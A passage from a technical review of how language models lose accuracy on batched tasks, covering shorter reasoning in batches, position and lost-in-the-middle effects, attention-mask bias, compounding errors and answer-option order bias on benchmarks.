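Li and colleagues built batches of 3 to 20 tasks from those that a model had solved three times out of three alone. Let T(1) be the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on a task alone and T(k) the number it spends on the same task in a batch of k. Across seven open-weight models and six datasets, the ratio roughly followed a power law:

T(k) / T(1) ≈ kᵐ, with a median m of −0.54.

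In a batch of ten tasks, each task gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone (10^−0.54 ≈ 0.29). The share is 55% in a batch of three and 20% in a batch of twenty. Total reasoning still grows slowly with batch size, so ten tasks together get about 2.9 times as much as one task alone.

The models differed widely. The table gives each model's median m over the six datasets, the share of reasoning this implies for a batch of six, and the change in accuracy when the model got GPQA-Diamond questions in random batches of six. Developers trained the three models whose names start with R1 to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

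| Model | Median m | Reasoning left per task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | −0.15 | 76% | −4.0 points |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | −0.46 | 44% | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.55 | 37% | −9.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.56 | 37% | −5.3 points |
| R1 Qwen3 8B | −0.61 | 34% | −12.6 points |
| R1 Qwen 7B | −0.62 | 33% | −25.5 points |
| R1 Llama 8B | −0.68 | 30% | −15.6 points |

In general, the more a model shortened its reasoning, the more accuracy it lost, though not in strict order. The power law is also only a rough guide for the R1 models. On the competition problems of MATH-500, R1 Qwen 7B hardly shortened its reasoning (m = −0.04) but still lost 23 points.

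Li and colleagues measured only the total output of Claude Opus 5, so their results don't show how it divided its reasoning among the questions in a batch. In batches of six, its average output per question fell by 18%, from 689 tokens to 564. In batches of ten, it lost about 7 points, which shows that a leading model can also fail on questions it reliably solves alone.

Within a batch, long and short tasks lost roughly the same proportion of their reasoning, but the errors were concentrated on the tasks that took the most reasoning when given alone. Li and colleagues explain this by how much reasoning the model can cut from each task and still solve it. Suppose one task normally gets 1,000 tokens but needs only 250, while another gets 8,000 and needs 5,000. In a batch of ten, the first gets 290 tokens, which is still enough, but the second gets 2,320, so the model fails it.

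Which tasks fail depends on the model. For a given model, the losses on individual tasks correlated at 0.81 between batch sizes, so mostly the same tasks failed regardless of the batch's size or the other tasks in it. Between models, the correlation was only 0.24. A user could learn which tasks are safe to batch with one model, but would have to test them again for another.

Shorter reasoning often improved accuracy on questions that need little working. When R1 Llama 8B answered yes-or-no general knowledge questions in batches of six, it wrote 82% less per question and its accuracy rose from 58.9% to 65.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that models reason too long about such questions when asked them one at a time, and that this can lead them away from a correct answer.

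### Testing whether shorter reasoning causes the errors

Batching changes more than the length of the reasoning, so using fewer tokens might not be the cause of the extra errors. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the model each task alone and stopping its reasoning once it had used as many tokens as it had for that task in the batch, plus a small allowance for text such as restating the question.

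The models again made more errors as the limit tightened, and losses were again largest on tasks that normally took long reasoning. Shorter reasoning can therefore produce this pattern even when the prompt contains no other tasks. But the forced stop caused larger losses than batching did. A model stopped in mid-calculation may have no answer yet, whereas a model working through a batch can take a shorter route and reach one. The test therefore cannot show how much of the loss in a batch comes from shorter reasoning.

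How much accuracy a model loses when it shortens its reasoning can depend on its training. The developers of OLMo 3 7B released versions from three training stages: after it had learned to imitate worked solutions, after it had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and after training that rewarded answers a program could check. All three versions shortened their reasoning by similar amounts when answering questions in batches, but the last one lost much less accuracy than the other two. Training on checked answers seems to have made short reasoning more reliable without making the model reason longer.

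### The cut starts with the first question

A tired person works carefully at first and less carefully later. If models did the same, they would spend about as much reasoning on the first question in a batch as they do when it is asked alone. Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConPress* by placing a second question after a maths problem and measuring the reasoning on the maths problem.

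Li and colleagues found that adding a second question shortened a model's reasoning on the first by about half, even when the second question was easy. Adding "1+1=?" shortened it by 43% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (which they call R1 Qwen 7B) and by 49% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A hard second question shortened it by 49% and 46%, respectively. An added statement shortened it by only 15% and 9%, and an instruction to be concise by 23% and 25%.

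Fatigue cannot explain these cuts in reasoning, because the model had not answered anything before it reached the first problem. It also did not need to save effort for "1+1", so the presence of another question seems to matter more than how much work that question requires.

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) also put two problems in one prompt. They used 400 olympiad-level maths problems, each appearing once in first place and once in second.

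| Model | Correct alone | Change in first place | Change in second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | −14.5 points | −17.0 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | −6.8 points | −12.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | −7.7 points | −16.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | −10.0 points | −9.5 points |

On average, accuracy was 10 points lower when a problem came first than when it was given alone, and only another 4 points lower when it came second. On programming tasks, however, gpt-oss-120b got 51% correct when the problem came first and 86% when it came second, while Qwen3.5-27B got 78% in both positions.

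In the longer batches of 20 MATH-500 problems, where Li and colleagues saw errors increase towards the end, most models also wrote fewer reasoning tokens on later problems. Qwen3.8 27B, whose accuracy stayed level, reasoned about as long on late problems as on early ones. Position affected reasoning length less than batch size did.

Deng and colleagues found indirect evidence in the other direction. They had a model answer questions in batches of three, then trained it on its own correct reasoning to make it reason more briefly. Training on reasoning from the first question in each batch reduced the model's token use by 49%, while training on reasoning from the third reduced it by 38%. If later questions always got the shortest reasoning, training on the third should have had the larger effect. But the training data contained only correct answers, so it may not represent how the model usually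 reasons at each position.

### When the budget runs out

The cuts described so far happened even though the models had room to write more. Fan and colleagues limited that room by giving seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. The prompt included the budget, the points for each question and an instruction to maximise the score. The models could answer in any order and skip questions.

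| Questions in the exam | Correlation of effort with position | Correlation of effort with difficulty | Correlation of effort with points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

Later questions got fewer tokens, and this correlation was stronger in longer exams. Fan and colleagues adjusted these figures for difficulty, so a chance cluster of hard questions near the start does not explain them. The number of points a question was worth barely affected how many tokens it got.

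A limited reasoning budget explains this drop in effort more simply than fatigue does. Suppose a model works through a ten-question exam in order, with a budget that covers only four questions. It gives full effort to questions 1 to 4 and none to the rest. The correlation between effort and position is then −0.85, although the model worked on each question it reached as carefully as it would have if given that question alone.

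A second experiment by Fan and colleagues is close to this example. Four models each had 3,000 tokens to predict the output of 20 short programs, and a typical program took about 1,000 tokens when given alone. Almost every run used up the budget. The models worked in list order and seriously attempted only 21–23% of the programs (four to five).

A tester can separate the two causes by raising the token budget until every question fits. A decline caused by scarcity should then disappear, while a fatigue effect should remain. The position test by Li and colleagues nearly meets this condition, because responses to 20 MATH-500 problems used on average only 29% of the available tokens. However, for one combination of model and batch size, 10% of the responses to MATH-500 batches hit the limit, which could have added some late errors.

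Even with limited tokens, the models could have started with the questions that offered the most points for the least work. In ten-question exams, they used 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed even when given each one alone with up to 40,960 tokens. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still mostly followed the order of the list. They scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

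In 20-question exams, telling five open-weight models to plan how they divided their effort raised the share of questions they seriously attempted from 40% to 54%. The effort they put into a question still had almost no relation to the points it was worth.

### What models leave out

Testing whether models stop at the first acceptable answer, as satisficers do, requires checking which part of the reasoning disappears. Rodionov and colleagues did this with single problems accompanied by irrelevant material. In one version, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays came before the problem. In another, the model had already answered an unrelated problem in an earlier turn.

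Both versions shortened the reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 43% less on the olympiad problems when they followed Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the largest reduction, writing 74% less on GPQA-Diamond after an earlier turn, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. As with batches, accuracy fell most on medium and hard problems.

The models reasoned less even after they had found a possible answer. In Qwen3-32B, Shakespeare text shortened the reasoning before the first possible answer by 12% and the reasoning after it, where a model checks its answer or tries another method, by 36%.

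Rodionov and colleagues then removed the last 64 tokens from reasoning that the model had nearly finished, and had it continue the same text in different contexts. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when it also contained 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model also expressed more confidence in the same unfinished reasoning when the irrelevant text was present. For reasoning that came from runs without irrelevant text, it gave the highest confidence rating 62% of the time with the problem alone and 90% of the time with the irrelevant text added.

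This is close to weak satisficing if more work would have led to better answers. Rodionov and colleagues tested whether it would by appending "Wait, let's check everything again" to the shortened reasoning and letting the model continue.

| Model | Shortened reasoning | Extra check, Shakespeare kept | Extra check, Shakespeare removed | Problem alone from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
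| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

The extra check corrected some answers, and it worked better after the irrelevant text was removed. With that text removed, Gemma 4 31B recovered most of its loss. Qwen3.5-27B recovered less than a quarter, so the lack of a final check explains only a small part of its errors. It may have made a mistake earlier that a late check did not fix.

### Tiredness, pacing or training

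Several of these results fit satisficing theory. Most models reason less on late questions, mainly by checking less, and accuracy drops most on hard questions. Under the theory, difficulty should also depend on ability, and different models do fail on different tasks.

The theory's account of motivation fits models much less well. In the theory, people lose interest as an interview goes on, but models cut their reasoning from the first question. People can also pace themselves from the start if they see that a questionnaire is long, but pacing cannot easily explain why "1+1" has almost the same effect as a hard problem, or why Shakespeare has any effect, since neither gives the model much work to save effort for.

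Incentives also seem to matter less to models than to people. The Indian loan officers described earlier judged applications more independently when their pay depended more strongly on accuracy, whereas the models in the shared-budget exams hardly responded to points. Rodionov and colleagues tried a prompt that demanded the greatest possible effort and forbade shortcuts. With this prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more, but the Shakespeare text still cut its reasoning by 51%, the same as without the prompt.

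Srivastava and colleagues suggest three other explanations, none of which they tested. Fitting several answers into one response may shorten each one, a brief first answer may set the style for the rest, or the presence of other questions may suggest that none needs exhaustive work. A brief first answer could explain a decline across a batch, but not a cut in the first answer. The other two do not explain the effect of adding Shakespeare text, which contains no additional questions.

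An explanation based on training fits more of the evidence. Models may learn to reason at length mostly from single problems in short prompts, and this habit may carry over poorly to other prompts. Rodionov and colleagues found that a version of OLMo 3 7B without reasoning training wrote 26% more after a passage of Shakespeare, while the versions with reasoning training wrote 20% to 29% less.

They then trained one of the reasoning versions further on a tenth of its original training data, with irrelevant text or conversation added to most of the examples. This almost removed the effect on reasoning length, which suggests that the effect was not a fixed limit of the model's design. On MATH-500, the model wrote 2,806 tokens per problem after 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare and 2,869 without them. Accuracy was still lower with the added text, at 93.8% compared with 96.1%, so a long prompt can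 cause errors even when the model reasons for nearly as long.

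## Long inputs, attention and earlier answers as other causes

The tests with Shakespeare's plays showed that a long prompt can lower accuracy before a model has answered anything. The text in the context window can also cause a decline along a batch that looks like fatigue. The cause may be an item's position in a long input, the way the network handles early text, or mistakes in the model's earlier answers.

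### Text in the middle of a long input

In 2023, Liu, Lin and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* that models can miss information depending on where it appears in the input. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-1.3 and other models of that time 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer, and they moved it around the list.

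The models were usually most accurate when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and least accurate when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only that passage and 56.1% when given no passages. When the passage was in the middle of 20 or 30, the model's accuracy could fall below 56.1%.

A U-shaped accuracy curve can look like fatigue. In a batch of 25, accuracy would fall from slot 1 to slot 13, then recover by slot 25, but a tester who stopped at slot 13 would see only a steady decline.

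Some newer models still have trouble with the middle of a long input. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved a grade-school maths problem from the end of an input to the middle. They surrounded it with maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without answers, or neutral prose from Wikipedia and the news. The table shows how the move changed accuracy, in percentage points, for one older model (MiMo-v2-Flash) and four newer ones.

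| Model | Among worked solutions, 64,000 tokens | Among unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −76 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −56 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −32 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −20 |

Each figure compares 50 problems in each place, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Position alone does not explain the large losses. In 64,000 tokens of neutral prose, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 2 points higher with the problem in the middle than at the end. Across the five older models in the study, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. The models often seem to have solved the wrong problem, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from the other questions may explain the results better than sensitivity to position. In a batch,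 where every question needs an answer, the same failure would appear as a mix-up between items.

Zhang and colleagues did not put the problem at the start, so their results fit either a U-shape or accuracy that rises all the way to the end. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* that models tended to do better when the answer came later in the input. They gave models lists of about 80,000 tokens, such as hotel search results, and put the record with the answer in one of eight places. Accuracy varied with position by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral-large, both now old. In a batch, this bias could hide a fatigue effect but could not be mistaken for one, because it favors later items.

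Other tests have found no effect of position. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested a rule at five positions in a coding agent's instruction file and detected no U-shape, although the test could have missed a small one.

Changing the number of items in a test can also accidentally change their positions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to find several facts in a long text. The model found all of them 25% of the time when there were four and 85% when there were eight. The program that placed the facts had put more of them near the end in the eight-fact version. With fixed positions, the model succeeded in all 30 trials, in texts of up to 28,000 tokens.

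Long inputs can also make models stop a task early, which looks even more like fatigue. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found that four leading models abandoned long searches, or gave uncertain wrong answers, well before the context window was full. The models searched further with methods that kept the context shorter. But failed attempts accumulate along with text during a search, so either could make models stop searching early.

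### How attention favours early text

The design of the network may partly explain these patterns. Language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers and store a list of numbers for each token. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on. The weights add up to 1, and the network uses them to mix information from those tokens into the token's own numbers.

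A causal mask sets each token's attention weights on all later tokens to zero. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that this stops a model from seeing the next token while it learns to predict it. The mask also gives early tokens an advantage. Suppose a text has three tokens, each token gives equal weight to itself and every token before it, and nothing else carries information between layers. The table shows where the information in the third token comes from.

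| Number of layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

After the first layer, half of token 2's representation already comes from token 1, so in the second layer token 3 receives information from token 1 both directly and through token 2. Each further layer adds more routes like these.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a network made only of attention layers with a causal mask, the share of information from the first token approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. The proof assumes the network's weights stay within certain bounds.

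Position encodings, which give the network information about where tokens are, can have the opposite effect by favouring nearby tokens. One method lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance, so its weight in a single layer is multiplied by about e^(−mx) at a distance of x tokens, where m sets the strength of the effect. Rotary encoding, a common alternative, rotates the vectors used to compute attention scores by an angle that depends on the token's position. Under some simplifying assumptions, this also favours nearby tokens, but more weakly.

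For the first method, Wu and colleagues showed that the combined influence of a token x places back is roughly proportional to

C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx),

where t is the number of layers after the first and C(t + x, x) counts the routes through which information can travel that distance. The second factor favours recent tokens, while the first grows with distance and depth. The product is largest at about x = t / (eᵐ − 1). With m = 0.1, that is 95 tokens back for t = 10 and 190 tokens back for t = 20, so deeper networks draw on earlier text.

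These results concern the flow of information, so Wu and colleagues tested accuracy separately by training small networks to find the right one of eight items. Deeper networks favoured early items more, as the theory predicts. Accuracy was U-shaped, with a dip for the middle items, only when the networks had position encodings and their training data often had the answer in the first or last place. Training data may therefore be as important as the mask, although MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* presents the work as the discovery of the mechanism behind the neglect of the middle.

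Real models also have residual connections, which carry each token's own numbers forward from one layer to the next. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) added these to the theory in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They proved, under an assumption that real models nearly meet, that stronger residual connections shift influence towards recent tokens. Together with the mask and position encodings, this often gives a U-shaped pattern of influence. Across 30 combinations of models and texts, the average discrepancy between the predicted and measured influence of each token was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections.

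Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the U-shape in untrained networks with random weights. Removing rotary encoding barely changed it. In these networks, the advantage at the end is limited to the very last token, so it cannot by itself explain why models use the last of 20 passages well. Chowdhury does not claim that influence measures retrieval accuracy or that training cannot overcome the bias. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) cautions that a mask and residual connections are not enough to prove that every network with them neglects the middle.

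If the mask's effect dominates, accuracy should be highest for the first items in a batch, fall quickly and then level off. Fatigue should continue to lower accuracy later on, but the two patterns are easy to confuse in a short batch.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

When models listed five facts in one answer, their errors clustered, either because one mistake led to the next or because the topic was hard throughout. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by editing the models' earlier answers.

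They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues then replaced the earlier answers, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

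Many models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were correct, which suggests an effect of length. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect on turn 100 after correct answers, so larger size largely removed the effect of length, at least over 100 turns. These models still did worse after wrong answers.

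Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

This feedback can make accuracy decline along the batch even if nothing else changes. Suppose a model gets 2% of questions wrong when all its earlier answers are right, and its error rate rises by 0.9 percentage points for every 1% of earlier answers that are wrong. On average, it will get 2% of first questions wrong, about 7% of tenth questions and about 9% of hundredth questions. But the error rate will still be 2% at any position in batches with no mistakes so far.

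Reasoning may prevent earlier errors from lowering later accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models' training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns helped. The second explanation would not apply to a model that works through a whole batch in one trace, because its earlier reasoning stays in the context.

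Other evidence suggests that newer models are also affected. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that mistakes in the context reduced the performance of strong models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 38% on maths and 40% on coding. The tests included mistakes suggested by the user, so these figures do not measure only the effect of a model's own answers.

An error that the model recovers from may have the opposite effect. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors in which an AI agent had recovered from the first error. The agents also recovered from the second in 76.0% of cases when it was of the same type and 47.5% when it was of a different type. Some types of error may simply be easier to recover from, but the agents may also have reused a correction that had worked.

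### Removing the model's earlier answers

A tester can also remove earlier answers instead of correcting them. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* with grade-school maths problems that a user revealed piece by piece. Models do worse on these than on problems given all at once, partly because they guess at missing details and then keep relying on the guesses. Replacing the models' earlier replies with a short placeholder recovered part of the lost accuracy.

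The placeholder also made the conversation shorter, so this result alone does not show whether content or length caused it. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on real conversations. They had found that 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 carried over something unsuitable from an earlier reply, such as a false fact or code for a different method. For the 96 replies in the three most common categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had the model answer again. None of the 96 problems reappeared.

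This rules out length as the cause of those problems, but the test's design made that result likely, because a model cannot carry over a false fact that is no longer in the conversation. The unrelated text could still have caused other mistakes, which the test did not measure.

### Telling the causes apart

Running an item in a fresh context removes the long input, the earlier answers and any fatigue at once, so a tester needs to make other changes to separate their effects.

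| Cause | Expected pattern | Change to make | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in a long input | U-shape, or a rise towards the end | Move one item's text, but have the model answer the items in the same order | Errors depend on where the text is |
| Bias towards early text | Best at the start, then level | Put neutral text before the first item | The first items lose their advantage |
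| Earlier mistakes | More errors after mistakes | Correct the earlier answers | Late accuracy recovers |
| Fatigue | Steady decline with each item | Make all three changes | The decline remains |

A tester can move an item's text without changing when the model answers it by numbering the items and specifying the answer order. If item 20 appears first in the prompt but the model still answers it twentieth, a fatigue effect should stay the same.

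A tester can also use these changes to estimate how much each cause contributes. Suppose a model gets 90% of items right when each is given alone and 70% when they come 20th. If the tester replaces the first 19 items and their answers with neutral text of the same length, and accuracy is 86%, length accounts for about 4 of the 20 lost points. If the tester instead keeps the items but corrects the earlier answers, and accuracy rises to 78%, mistakes account for about 8. The other 8 could come from fatigue or from the content of the earlier items. This calculation assumes that the effects add up, which may not be true if, for example, mistakes do more harm in a longer text.

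Earlier answers are easiest to correct in a conversation with one item per turn and no written reasoning. If written reasoning stays in the context, it may contradict the corrected answer. Sinha and colleagues had this problem when they edited only the answers, so they also tried replacing the reasoning with steps that matched the edited answers, and earlier mistakes still lowered accuracy.

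## Order of answer options and survey questions put to models

Option order can change a model's answer even to a single question, where there is no batch to cause fatigue. In a fixed list of questions, option order can also produce a decline that looks just like fatigue.

### Moving the correct answer

Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, asked GPT-4o mini who was smarter, a son who can build Lego castles or a daughter who can design Lego gardens. The model chose whichever child was option (a). They report one run of each version, so this could be chance, but a tester who tried only one order might have reported a gender bias.

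According to Guan and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) found that the order of options in multiple-choice tests could cause large gaps in benchmark scores, and Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured some choices over others. Both groups proposed corrections that reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

To measure the bias, a tester can put the correct answer at (A) in every question, record the model's accuracy, and then do the same with (B), (C) and (D). A model that ignores order gets the same score all four times. The gap between a model's best and worst scores shows how much the position of the correct answer affects its accuracy.

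A simple model helps to interpret this gap. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, choosing place j with probability gⱼ. If every correct answer is in place j, then

score = k + (1 − k) × gⱼ,

and the gap between the best and worst places is

gap = (1 − k) × (largest g − smallest g).

A model that knows 60% of the answers and otherwise always guesses (A) scores 100% when every correct answer is at (A) and 60% when they are all somewhere else. On a four-option benchmark with the correct answers spread evenly across positions, it scores 60% + 40% × 25% = 70%. A model that knows just as much but guesses at random also scores 70%, so this score does not reveal the bias.

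A bias toward (A) affects the score if the correct answers are spread unevenly across the options. The same model scores 76% if 40% of the correct answers are at (A), and 64% if only 10% are. Within a single test, if (A) is correct for 25% of the questions in the first half and 10% in the second, accuracy falls from 70% to 64%, although the model works the same way throughout. Shuffling the options of each question separately prevents this.

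Shuffling the options once is a poor test for position bias. Guan and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the most relevant of several passages, and shuffling the passages lowered its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.49 to 0.45. A fixed preference for certain positions can explain this drop only if relevant passages were in those positions more often in the original order than in the shuffled one.

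### A preference for a letter or for a place

If the options always run from (A) to (D), a model that prefers the letter "A" and a model that prefers the first option give the same answers. To separate the two preferences, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also shuffled the letters, so that a question about a person's sex could list "B. Male" first and "A. Female" second. A model that prefers the letter "A" would then choose "Female", while one that prefers the first option would choose "Male".

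The researchers collected 3,000 responses per question from GPT-2, LLaMA and other models of that time. On most questions, the models favored both certain answer letters and certain positions in the list, but the letter preference was more common and usually stronger. Larger models had a weaker position preference, while the letter preference remained common at every size.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour "A" because many English sentences begin with it. Because "I" begins even more, they replaced the label "B" with "I", and small models then favoured "I" over "A". When they used about equally common letters, such as R, S and N, the preference for certain letters became somewhat less widespread, but the preference for certain positions grew considerably. Without a familiar letter to favour, the models seem to have relied more on order.

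### How much bias remains in newer models

In October 2026, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reported results of the four-place test for eight models on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the results combine preferences for letters with preferences for places. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst places.

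| Model | Answer only | Answer only, after five examples | "Let's think step by step" | Reasoning, after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
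| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The largest gap, 56.9 points, means that Qwen3-1.7B got at least 56.9% of the questions right with the correct answer in one position and wrong with it in another. The study concludes that larger models are less biased, which is clear from the smallest model's results but much less clear among the rest. Averaged over the four prompts, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 3.8 points, smaller than those of DeepSeek-V4 (4.6) and GPT-5.2 (4.4). With answers only, Qwen3-235B had almost twice the gap of Qwen3-8B.

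Larger models also answer more questions correctly without guessing, which shrinks the gap even if their guesses are as uneven as those of smaller models. A model that always guesses (A) has a gap of 40 points if it answers 60% of the questions correctly without guessing, and 5 points if it answers 95% that way. A small gap may therefore mean only that a model rarely guesses.

The three models whose gap grew after five solved examples may have copied the distribution of correct answers in those examples, if it was uneven across the letters. When a model answers questions in a batch, a run of C's among its earlier answers might likewise make it more likely to answer "C" again, or less likely if it tends to balance the letters.

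Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in most models but not in GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 was given no examples, its gap was the same with and without reasoning. When it was given five, the gap was 8.1 points with reasoning and 2.2 without.

The same study tested translated questions with the step-by-step prompt. The gap for Qwen3-32B rose from 2.9 points in English to 29.5 in Arabic, and the gap for GPT-5.2 rose from 3.6 to 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4 had gaps of only 1.6 to 3.4 points in the four other languages. Each of these tests used 1,425 questions, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 2 points.

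According to the study, reasoning models are nearly immune to the bias, but it tested this only on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and DeepSeek-V4 had little bias for reasoning to remove. The test of Claude Opus 5 described earlier also found very little bias, with or without extra reasoning. GPT-5.2 is no longer among OpenAI's strongest models, so its results may not apply to the newest ones.

### A model that almost always answered "A"

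Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, compressed a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by limiting most of its weights to three values. The compressed model scored 22.97% on MMLU, a little below the 25% expected from random guessing. It answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions, or 98.6%.

The score therefore barely measures the model's knowledge. A model that always answers "A" is right exactly when the correct answer is A, so 22.97% mostly reflects how often A was correct. If the benchmark had put every correct answer at (A), the same model would have scored close to 100%.

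To find out whether the bias was hiding knowledge, Malik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the model's internal state. The classifier was right 43.8% of the time for the original model and 26.7% for the compressed one. The compressed model had lost most of the knowledge that MMLU tests, which its score could not have shown.

The original model's answers were also skewed, but in the opposite direction. It answered "D" to 59% of the questions and "A" to only 2%, yet it scored 44.7%, so a model can strongly prefer one letter and still have real knowledge.

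A model can also score well by always giving the same answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the compressed model gave the same answer every time and scored 62.7%, because that answer was correct for that share of the questions. Malik and colleagues caught such cases by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", then averaging the two. A model that always says "yes" gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%.

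This check would also help with late slots in a batch. If a model answered "A" to the last 20 questions regardless of their content, its accuracy there would fall to about 25%, the same as random guessing. Counting how often it chose each letter would distinguish the two.

### Human survey experiments repeated on models

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers compare how often a model gives each answer to different versions of a question. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with nine now-old models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They took questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, changed each one in a way known to affect people's answers, and collected 50 answers to each version.

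The researchers reversed the order of the answer options in 271 questions. Other changes included rewording a neutral question to begin with "Wouldn't you agree", asking whether to "forbid" something instead of "allow" it, and adding a "don't know" option. As a control, they scrambled letters or added typing errors, which do not normally change people's answers.

No model matched the human pattern for all five kinds of change, though Llama 2 70B came closest. Every model reacted to at least some of the spelling errors. The chat versions of Llama 2 generally reacted less than the base versions to the changes that affect people, but more to the spelling errors. A tester who had tested only the changes that affect people could have mistaken general sensitivity to wording for a human bias.

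Reversing the order of the options shifted the answers of all three base versions of Llama 2 in one direction. Of the six other models, all of which had further training to follow instructions, four shifted in the opposite direction and two showed no clear effect. Tjuatja and colleagues' formula for this shift leaves it unclear which direction indicates a preference for early options, so the results show that the models differed but not which of them resembled people.

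More recent work also suggests that survey methods can work differently on models than on people. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had people and eleven models rate descriptions of imaginary job applicants, tenants and others. In people, such descriptions hide a study's purpose and reduce the pressure to give socially acceptable answers. The models trained to follow instructions still gave socially acceptable answers, for example by rating members of marginalised groups more favourably. They were shown each rating scale in both directions so that option order would not distort the comparison.

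### What is left after shuffling the options

Shuffling the options and averaging the answers removes position bias, but the averages may depend very little on what the question asks. Across all orders, a model that always picks "A" chooses "male" and "female" equally often. It also chooses "yes" half the time when asked whether someone gave birth in the past year, although most people answer "no".

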